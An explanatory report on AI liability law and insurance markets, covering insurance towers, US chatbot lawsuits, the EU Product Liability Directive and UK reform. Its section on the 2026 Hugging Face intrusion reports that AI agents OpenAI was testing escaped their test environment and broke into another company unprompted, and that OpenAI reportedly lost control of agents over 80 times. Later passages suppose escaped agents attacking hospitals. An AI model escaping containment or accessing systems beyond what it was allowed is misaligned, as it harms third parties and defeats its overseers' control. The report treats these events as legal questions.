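# AI liability and insurance: how mature they are, and whether they could cover a catastrophe

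## Liability, insurance, and what it means for them to be mature or adequate

AI liability is the area of law that lets people harmed by an artificial intelligence system demand compensation from the companies that made, sold or used it. AI insurance lets those companies pass part of that cost, along with some losses of their own, to insurers. Both have drawn attention because the claims are now large. Families have sued chatbot developers over suicides, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors. More than 60 American insurers filed in 2026 for the right to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

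Commentators often judge AI liability and AI insurance by how far they have developed, and conclude that both are in their infancy. Whether they could pay for a catastrophe is a separate question that needs its own tests.

### How a harm becomes a payment

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI system to check prescriptions. The chain is a deployer, meaning a business that uses an AI system in its own work or products. The system may run on a model from a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The system approves a dangerous combination of drugs, and several patients suffer organ damage. To be compensated, the patients have to bring a claim and show that someone is liable, meaning legally required to compensate them. Most claims of this sort end in a settlement, and a court decides the rest.

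The liability rule determines what the patients must prove. Under negligence, they have to show that the defendant owed them care, took less care than a reasonable company would have taken, and injured them as a result. Under strict liability, the defendant owes compensation even if it took every sensible precaution, though the patients must still prove the injury and its cause. Product liability, the law of defective products, lets injured people sue a manufacturer they never had a contract with. Lawyers often describe it as strict, but American courts commonly judge a design by whether a reasonable alternative existed, which reintroduces much of the negligence standard. The patients might therefore sue the pharmacy chain for trusting a system it had not checked, and the vendor for selling a defective one.

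Third-party insurance, or liability insurance, pays people whom the policyholder has harmed. First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as the cost of rebuilding stock records that an AI system corrupted. AI agents are systems that plan and act with little human oversight. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies need both kinds of insurance for them, because an agent can wreck its owner's data as easily as it can injure a customer. In the United States, a liability insurer usually also handles the policyholder's legal defence, and in a complicated case the lawyers can cost more than the damages. Insurers do not normally pay for harm that the policyholder caused on purpose.

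Coverage also depends on timing. An "occurrence" policy covers harm that happened while it was in force, however late the lawsuit is filed. After facing asbestos claims on policies several decades old, insurers turned to "claims-made" policies, which cover only claims made during the policy period. If a model causes damage this year and nobody notices until 2031, a claims-made policy from this year will not cover it.

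Suppose the pharmacy chain has $50 million of liability cover. No single insurer wanted to risk that much on one customer, so three of them provide it in layers, which brokers call a tower. The chain bears the first $1 million itself, which is its retention. Each insurer starts paying only when the layer below has run out, and the most it will pay is its limit.

| Who pays | Share of the loss | $30 million award | $80 million award |
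|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy chain (retention) | first $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Primary insurer | next $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Lower excess insurer | next $15 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Upper excess insurer | next $25 million | $4 million | $25 million |
| Pharmacy chain again | everything above $51 million | nothing | $29 million |

With the larger award, the chain must pay $29 million itself. If it has only $9 million left, the patients will not receive the other $20 million, even though they won in court. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when its assets and insurance are too small to pay the damages it could owe.

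The insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. If the primary insurer has reinsured half of its $10 million layer and pays out the full amount, it recovers $5 million from a reinsurer. Capacity is the total that insurers and reinsurers will put at risk, either on one customer ($50 million in this example) or on a whole kind of risk. A reinsurer covers many insurers, so its view of AI affects how much coverage all of them can sell.

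Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so the scope of liability sets the scope of the insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this point and describes insurance as the "de facto conduit" of the liability system. Weil and Arnold (2025) made the same point to a Californian working group, whose draft report on frontier AI they read as expecting insurance alone to make companies pay for the harm they cause. They replied that insurance likely will not work without liability, because a company that owes nothing has little to insure.

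Liability rules also depend on insurance. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability for businesses could raise the cost of insuring against injury and so hurt the people the rule is meant to protect. A legislature therefore cannot assume that insurers will fund whichever rule is most generous to victims.

### Who calls them immature, and about what

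The published assessments mostly avoid the word "infancy", and they differ a good deal in strength.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, concludes that the suitability of existing liability frameworks "remains uncertain". Harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users. Victims can already use tort law (the law of civil wrongs) and contract law against AI companies, however. The report mentions insurance only briefly, as one of many measures that could help societies adapt to shocks. It describes many of these measures as early or unevaluated, but they range from DNA screening to media literacy, so this is weak evidence about insurance in particular. According to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for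 Risk Managers* (2026), the broker WTW finds that liability frameworks and coverage structures "have not kept pace" with the use of AI.

The language about insurance is harsher. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on business use of AI agents, Trout and colleagues write that "insurers are not ready", and their abstract calls coverage "not fit for purpose". Their main evidence is that most of the exposure falls under silent cover, meaning policies whose wording neither includes nor excludes AI losses, so insurers carry the risk without having priced it. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up with an obvious interest in the gap in coverage. His co-authors include people from the insurers Generali and QBE, from Anthropic and OpenAI, and from several universities, though the report states that being listed does not mean agreeing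 with every claim.

RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) finds that companies are adopting AI quickly while the market for insuring the losses is "fragmented". RAND, which has no product to sell, drew on AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and the filings of admitted insurers, which hold a state licence and submit their policy forms to regulators. Unusual risks often go to specialist insurers outside that system, so the filings show only part of the coverage a frontier developer can buy.

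In 2025 the Geneva Association, a research body for the insurance industry, considered whether generative AI is insurable. Insurability is the degree to which private insurers can cover a risk and stay solvent. According to CSIS, the Association applied nine criteria that insurers have used for more than four decades, and generative AI failed three: the maximum possible loss, the frequency of losses, and information asymmetry, which here means that insurers cannot see what their customers are doing with AI. CSIS says in one passage that five more criteria are under strain and in another that six are, so the three failures are the more reliable finding. In *Artificial Insurance*, Kenneally reviews 15 categories of AI risk and calls the present market "fundamentally mis-aligned" with them.

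Other sources make milder claims. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that an insurance market for AI "is emerging". EconoFact finds that most AI-specific policies are fairly limited and often cover things that older policies may already have covered, and it sees these policies as a hint of a new standalone market. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) adds that existing policies, including cyber and general liability, already cover many AI risks. This weakens the simple form of the infancy claim, because much of the cover is old, although the uncertainty about how it applies is new.

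Most of this concerns everyday commercial losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) says traditional insurance cannot handle extreme losses and proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. Trout and colleagues are optimistic about insuring ordinary risks from AI agents by 2030, but they also expect extreme risks to need purpose-built institutions.

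### Marks of maturity

Motor insurance is a useful example of a mature system. Lawyers can usually predict who will pay after a collision, and insurers have decades of claims to use in setting prices. Six similar checks can help assess the maturity of AI liability and insurance.

- Settled rules of fault. Given agreed facts, both sides' lawyers should expect roughly the same result. For AI, the American Law Institute, whose restatements of the law American courts often follow, has a project on civil liability under way, with Geistfeld as its reporter, or principal drafter.
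- Loss records. Insurers need enough past claims, in a common format, to estimate how often losses happen and how large they are. Tufts Now reports that they lack reliable data on AI incidents.
- Standard wording. A buyer should be able to compare two policies without a lawyer reconciling the definitions. Trout and colleagues describe affirmative cover, whose wording expressly includes losses from AI, as early and inconsistent.
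- Priced products. The premium should change with the customer's use of AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is silent, as Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, reports.
- Sufficient capacity. Customers should be able to buy the limits they want at a price they will pay. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and that nobody sells it.
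- Claims tested in court. Judges should have ruled on what the wording means when an insurer refuses to pay. AI losses fit existing insurance categories poorly, and RAND expects disputes over coverage for that reason.

Standard policy wording is one mark of a mature insurance market, but it can leave customers with less cover. In the United States, the first standard AI clauses have been exclusions, which remove a kind of loss from a policy. CSIS observes that the usual next step, standard policies that offer cover in return for good governance, has not followed.

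### Tests of adequacy

Adequacy concerns results: victims get their money, the companies that create the risk have reason to prevent it, and cover survives the event.

Payment is the simplest test to check. It makes no difference to a victim whether the money comes from an insurer, a developer's bank account or a government. Anthropic is reportedly paying at least part of its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds, so a rich defendant can pass this test with little insurance. The patients in the pharmacy example would not be paid in full, even though the insurance tower worked as its insurers designed it.

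Preventing harm is a harder test than compensating victims, and liability and insurance could fail it even if every victim were fully compensated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many AI harms fall on outsiders, which leaves developers with too little reason to invest in avoiding them. Liability puts the cost back on the developer, but insurance then removes some of it, which reduces the developer's incentive to take care. This problem is called moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by charging careless customers more or refusing to cover them, but only if they can tell who is careless. CSIS says insurers cannot see which models their customers run, or whether the safety controls that customers claim to have exist.

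Survival means that insurers remain solvent and keep selling cover after a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues point to the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. Their worst case for AI is an event that causes about $100 billion of direct damage but erases several trillion dollars of economic output, because insurers withdraw just as the event sets off a slowdown. The scenario is an illustration rather than a forecast, but the disruption after September 11 is a precedent for the mechanism.

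These aims can conflict. Low limits help insurers survive but leave victims without full compensation. An unconditional government promise to pay for everything would compensate victims but give developers less reason to be careful.

### Three sizes of loss

An arrangement that passes all these tests for a $30 million award may fail them for a $30 billion disaster, so any assessment has to start with the size of the loss.

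Tower-scale losses are those that one company's insurance tower can pay. CSIS puts the top limits of specialist AI policies at $25–50 million per customer, and OpenAI's reported total cover at roughly $300 million. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, recounts that Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company. The upper limit of this band is therefore in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the largest developers and far lower for most deployers.

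Market-scale losses run from there to the low tens of billions. They exceed any one tower, but private insurers and reinsurers could in principle absorb them together if they had agreed beforehand to take the risk and had spread it widely. A $1.5 billion settlement falls in this range. Kalinich thinks insurers cannot price a fault in a widely used model that sets off thousands of claims at once. Losses from such a fault could also fall in this range, or they could be larger.

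Societal-scale losses are too big for private insurance markets. Trout and colleagues have in mind losses from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and loss of control over an AI system. The boundary in the low tens of billions is approximate because it shifts with how much capital insurers hold and how much of it other disasters have used up. Insurers use "catastrophic" more loosely, for rare events that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so the word covers the top of the tower-scale band and everything above it.

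### The argument for inadequacy

The case that AI liability and insurance could not cope with a rare, very large loss rests on five premises.

1. The rules on who owes compensation are unsettled.
2. Cover is thin beside the claims that could arise.
3. Insurers find the risk hard to price.
4. Losses are correlated, because one fault can strike many policyholders at once.
5. No public layer of money stands behind the private cover.

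Each already has some support. On thin cover, Hindustan Times reports that insurers specialising in AI put the potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, though these insurers have AI cover to sell. On correlation, Trout and colleagues report that three providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on, account for over 80% of deployments. On public money, CSIS is still urging Congress to prepare a backstop, a government promise to pay losses above a set level.

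The argument also assumes that nobody else would pay, though its supporters seldom say so. This assumption is weaker for market-scale losses, which a frontier developer with a large balance sheet might be able to cover. It is more plausible for societal-scale losses, where the damages could exceed the value of the company.

Unsettled rules, limited cover and poor pricing are to be expected in any young market, and may improve with time. They do not by themselves prove that the market is inadequate, because a market's maturity does not determine whether it is adequate. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, according to CSIS, and its policies still commonly exclude catastrophes. Governments, however, set up compensation for nuclear accidents before insurers had loss records to work from.

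Which premises matter therefore depends on the size of the loss. When a court awards $30 million against a single deployer, correlation matters little and no public layer is needed; the patients need a clear liability rule and an insurance policy that pays. For a societal-scale loss, correlation and the lack of a public layer matter most, and even a full set of court rulings on fault would not increase the money available.

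## Who is legally liable when AI causes harm today

Hardly any of the liability rules in force in late 2026 mention AI. People harmed by an AI system rely mainly on older negligence, product liability, consumer protection and contract law. These rules cover many AI harms, but they work better against the business that used a system than against the company that trained the model.

Deployers are easier to hold liable because they usually dealt with the victim directly. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found that Air Canada had carelessly misled him. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words and awarded him about C$812, including interest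 and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but it rests on the ordinary principle that a company is responsible for the information its website gives customers, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

### Suing a developer in the United States

A developer is liable in negligence only for harm that was foreseeable. If a model behaves harmfully in a way that nobody has seen before, the victim may struggle to prove that the developer should have expected it, according to Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, in *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, a New York Times article reprinted by The Indian Express. Foreseeability becomes easier to prove as incidents accumulate. Other experts in the article say that a company's liability can increase when it knew what its product might do.

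Product liability claims raise a different problem, because they apply only to products. The American Law Institute's restatement of product liability defines a product mainly as tangible property, and courts have long distinguished objects from the ideas in them. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. The court treated aeronautical charts differently because pilots use them as tools, and it suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product.

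A chatbot resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart. The leading ruling on which comparison to use is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit brought by a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after forming an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. A complaint about missing age checks therefore fits product law more easily than a complaint about one bad answer.

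The defendants also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers a chatbot's output. Judge Conway was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage of the case. The Indian Express reports this as a ruling against the defendants, which makes the order sound more final than it was.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the other familiar defence for internet companies, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can sue the user but usually not the network. Courts have not settled whether Section 230 also protects chatbot developers. A chatbot composes its own sentences, and the statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as one of its providers. A developer could reply that the substance came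 from the training data or the user's prompt. This reply is more plausible for a search engine's summary of other people's web pages than for a companion chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager.

### What courts have decided, and what remains alleged

Most of the well-known American rulings decide only whether a case may continue.

| Decision | What the court or tribunal decided | Did it decide who was liable? |
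|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, February 2024 | The airline misled a customer through its chatbot | Yes, the deployer |
| *Mobley v. Workday*, July 2024 and May 2025 | A vendor of hiring software can face discrimination claims as the agent of employers, and older applicants can pursue age claims together | No |
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, May 2025 | A false answer from ChatGPT did not defame a radio host | Yes, the developer won |
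| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, May 2025 | Most of the family's claims could proceed | No, and the parties later agreed to settle |
| The Soelberg estate's suit against OpenAI, April 2026 | A federal suit could run alongside a related state suit | No |

*Mobley* matters to software vendors because the claim does not depend on product liability. Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The court accepted that a vendor that takes over part of an employer's hiring decisions may have the same duty as the employer not to discriminate. It did not find that the software had discriminated.

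In *Walters*, ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. The journalist neither believed nor published the claim. The Georgia court noted OpenAI's warnings about errors and found that OpenAI was not at fault and that Walters had suffered no damage. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google. It alleges that Google's AI-written search summaries falsely said the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. If it can prove those cancellations, it will have a stronger case than Walters because it can show financial loss.

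Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. Settlements may compensate families sooner than trials would, but they set no legal precedent on whether a chatbot's maker must pay for a suicide.

The suits against OpenAI are now more numerous. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide and helped him plan it. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death, blaming his "misuse" of the product and citing terms of service that forbid users to seek advice on suicide (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). That defence raises a difficult question for OpenAI about foreseeability, because a company that forbids a use has evidently anticipated it.

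The Soelberg litigation concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. His mother's estate sued in state court, and his own estate sued in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI argued the federal suit duplicated the state suit. Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed because a chatbot might contribute to a suicide and to a killing in different ways. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death.

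*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 complaints filed against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, helped bring some of the private suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). Later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). California's courts have grouped many of the earlier suits into one coordinated proceeding, so a single ruling there on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect many families.

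State governments have mostly sued over deception instead. The eight October complaints chiefly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. A deception claim lets a state avoid the argument over whether software is a product. Florida went further in June, pleading negligence and strict liability as well as consumer-protection claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It wants damages, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. British Columbia has also sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, as Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports.

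If a state won its case, the people who were hurt would not necessarily receive compensation. Civil penalties usually go to the government, and an injunction only changes what the company does next.

### How contracts move the loss

When one business sells AI to another, their contract often matters more than tort law. Technology contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose the pharmacy chain from the earlier example pays its AI vendor $2 million a year and owes injured patients $30 million because of a fault in the vendor's system. Under such a cap, the chain could recover no more than $2 million from the vendor, and it or its insurers would have to pay the other $28 million.

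An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. AI vendors do offer indemnities, but usually only for intellectual property claims. Such an indemnity covers the chain if a photographer sues because the system reproduced a copyrighted picture, but not if a patient sues over an injury. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms have both combined this kind of indemnity with a twelve-month cap, though a large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

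The cap binds only the parties to the contract. The patients never agreed to it, so they can sue the vendor for their whole loss if they can establish a claim in negligence or product liability. Contracts therefore concentrate losses on deployers when victims sue only the deployer or when the loss is the deployer's own. If an AI agent wrecks a chain's stock records, for example, the chain may have no remedy beyond the capped refund.

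### The European Union's new product rules

The EU has settled by legislation some questions that American judges are still deciding. Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products sold or put into service after 9 December 2026. Its central change, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), is that software counts as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it as a cloud service, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product may still be liable for it.

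Liability is strict, but a claimant still has to prove a defect and its link to the damage. Most patients could not prove this about a neural network, so the directive changes the rules of evidence. Once a patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer may rebut each presumption.

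National legislatures have some room to vary these rules. Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the test of difficulty, which helps claimants, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). In Germany, a court can order disclosure from outsiders such as software suppliers. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) adds that outsiders may withhold trade secrets, and that their failure to disclose does not create a presumption of defect.

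Compensation covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or loss of data that the owner did not use solely for work. The old caps and the €500 threshold for property claims disappear. Manufacturers remain liable for defects introduced by their own updates and for failing to provide security updates. They cannot reduce what they owe by blaming a hacker who exploited a weakness in the product.

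Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. It does not cover damage to property used exclusively for work, or pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from an injury or from damage to property. A European in Derek Mobley's position could not use it to claim wages from a job he never got, and a company in Wolf River's position could not use it to claim for lost contracts.

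Manufacturers also keep a "state of the art" defence in most cases. It succeeds if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Eversheds Sutherland note that states may remove this defence in whole or in part. The defence could decide important cases about AI models, because their developers often cannot explain or predict particular behaviour.

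Implementation is running late. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished writing the directive into national law. Another 12 member states had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany published its Act on 27 October, which raises the number that have finished to at least three. Sweden will miss the deadline if its parliament adopts the bill as drafted, because the proposed start date is 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Products already on the market stay under the old rules. But Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules, and AI companies update their models often.

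In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the product liability directive. It would have covered claims based on fault, including those the product rules leave out. It would also have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

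In an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the Act does not give injured people a claim for compensation. It sets duties for AI companies and lets regulators fine them. Compliance with those duties can still affect a product liability claim, because courts may consider legally required safety standards when they decide whether a product is defective. Lawmakers have postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so this help for claimants will also come later.

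Italy has introduced its own AI liability rules without waiting for European ones. Since 30 September 2026, people harmed by an AI system there have been able to seek disclosure of evidence and rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation. They can also sue the defendant's liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. If other countries legislate separately, Europe could end up with uniform rules for defective AI products but different national rules for other AI liability claims.

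### The United Kingdom

British victims still rely on the common law of negligence and the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament passed to implement the EU's original product liability directive. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed bringing software and AI under strict product liability. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, according to its *Product liability* page. The final report should follow in late 2027, and any legislation would come later. Northern Ireland is an exception because its post-Brexit arrangements require it to adopt the new EU directive by the December deadline.

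The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, has drafted a statement on how existing law applies to AI. The statement is guidance, so judges can disagree with it. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains that, under the draft, nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong. Vicarious liability is the rule that makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs, so an employer can still be liable if an employee uses the system carelessly at work. The draft also covers professional negligence and false statements by chatbots, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*.

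### American safety statutes and licensed verifiers

New York and California have also begun to regulate frontier developers, but neither state's statute gives an injured person a right to sue for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's SB 53, signed three months earlier, works in much the same way. A victim could still try to use a developer's published safety plan in an ordinary negligence case, as evidence of what the company itself considered careful.

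Another approach would tie liability to private inspection. Under a 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The approach appeals to developers because they would know in advance what counts as enough care, and to the state because specialist inspectors can update their standards faster than a legislature can.

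Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that developers would choose and pay the verifiers, so a verifier that demands expensive safeguards may lose business to a more lenient rival. Supporters reply that the state can withdraw the licences of lax verifiers. That threat works best where failures are frequent enough to expose poor inspection. If disasters are rare, a verifier could be lenient for years before anyone noticed, and the victims of the first disaster would have to sue a developer that the verifier had certified.

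### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that they did this without being told to target the company. The known harm was modest. The agents reached some internal data and credentials, and Hugging Face faced a potentially costly clean-up. Hugging Face was not involved in the test and had not agreed to any liability cap or terms of service, so its claim depends on tort law and statute.

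Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that OpenAI would have been vicariously liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a work exercise. Neither American nor British law treats an AI agent as an employee or as a person who can commit a wrong, so vicarious liability does not apply. The US federal anti-hacking statute has a similar gap because it covers only people who "intentionally" access a computer without permission. OpenAI intended to run the test, but there is no sign that it intended the break-in.

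The remaining claim is negligence, which Weil thought in July would be hard for Hugging Face to prove, since testing a model with weakened safeguards may be a reasonable way to learn what it can do. The claim now looks stronger. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI told officials it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state also alleges the company ignored or missed signs of the escape before the attack. If California proves this, OpenAI could hardly call the risk unforeseeable. Hugging Face would still face a rule, common in American states, that limits negligence claims for purely financial losses. A court might have to decide whether that rule covers the cost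 of cleaning up a computer system.

Weil would hold frontier AI developers liable without proof of carelessness. American law already imposes this strict liability for a few activities that stay dangerous however carefully people do them, such as blasting with explosives or keeping wild animals. Weil argues that frontier AI development belongs among them. Porcaro (2026) makes a similar case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* and adds that, under strict liability, juries would not have to decipher cutting-edge research to work out what reasonable care requires.

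Courts might not accept this for two reasons. First, the American Law Institute's modern version of the doctrine covers physical harm, but the intrusion damaged data and confidence. Second, ordinary care might have prevented the escape. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that some security researchers blame a misconfigured test environment. If they are right, the incident is a poor fit for a doctrine meant for dangers that care cannot remove, and a negligence claim would be stronger.

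Legislators could settle the matter before a court does. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would impose strict liability, making a developer liable however careful it had been, when its AI system does something that would be wrongful for a human and no user or intermediary was at fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work and could curtail open-source development. The open-source concern is serious, because a developer that releases its model for anyone to modify cannot supervise what others do with it, but it has little bearing on this incident, because OpenAI built the models, weakened their safeguards and ran the test itself.

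The European product directive would not have helped Hugging Face either. Companies cannot claim under it, and it applies only to products that have been placed on the market or put into service. One of the models was unreleased and under internal test, so it probably met neither condition. Partly for this reason, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability act that covers testing and development. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also lists harm before commercial release among the issues in the renewed European debate.

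Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of the agents' activity and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. According to Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, he seemed to hint in an interview that his company was too small to fight a frontier developer in court. Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, which would remove that disadvantage but may also bring commercial reasons not to sue.

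Others have brought the suits. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September under California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws. It asked for a court order to keep the company's systems out of other people's computers (California Political Review, *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law*, 2026). The group says that, as far as it knows, nobody has hacked it. This could defeat the case, because private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law must have lost money or property. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

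California's attorney general, who does not face that obstacle, sued on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The state is seeking court orders, the return of any improper gains, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It has not asked for damages to cover Hugging Face's clean-up costs.

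## Whether liability can reach a catastrophe larger than the company that caused it

The Hugging Face intrusion did little lasting damage. If the same agents had shut down a hospital network or a national payment system, the victims would have relied on the same negligence law to seek compensation for far larger losses. Several legal rules could have defeated their claims, and even if they had won, OpenAI might not have been able to pay.

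RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, addresses the liability of developers whose models "inflict, or are used to inflict, large-scale harm". A model that attacks a hospital unprompted raises different legal problems from one that helps a criminal attack it. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Ramakrishnan, analyzes both. He teaches law at Yale, and The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists him and Geistfeld as reporters on the American Law Institute's AI project, so his views may influence what judges later read.

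### Proving fault and cause

To win a negligence claim, a victim has to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and that would have prevented the disaster. Weil expects this to be extremely difficult in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposals. Suppose the agent that shut down the hospital network had passed every test the industry knew how to run. The hospital might argue that the developer should not have built or released it, but current law does not count such restraint as a reasonable precaution.

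The company also holds most of the evidence. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that secrecy about testing and safety measures makes it hard to establish liability after an accident. Their proposal, which draws on practice in nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare, would require developers to document their safety work.

Ramakrishnan is more hopeful about proof. He thinks that if a model behaves outrageously, the developer probably either skipped a check that would have revealed the danger or knew of the danger and released the model anyway. He would therefore let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone, much as courts let juries do when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window. A bolder version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. Either version would help a hospital attacked by an escaped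 agent, but would not do much for the victims of a weapon whose maker had asked a model a biology question and got a correct answer, because the model did not obviously malfunction.

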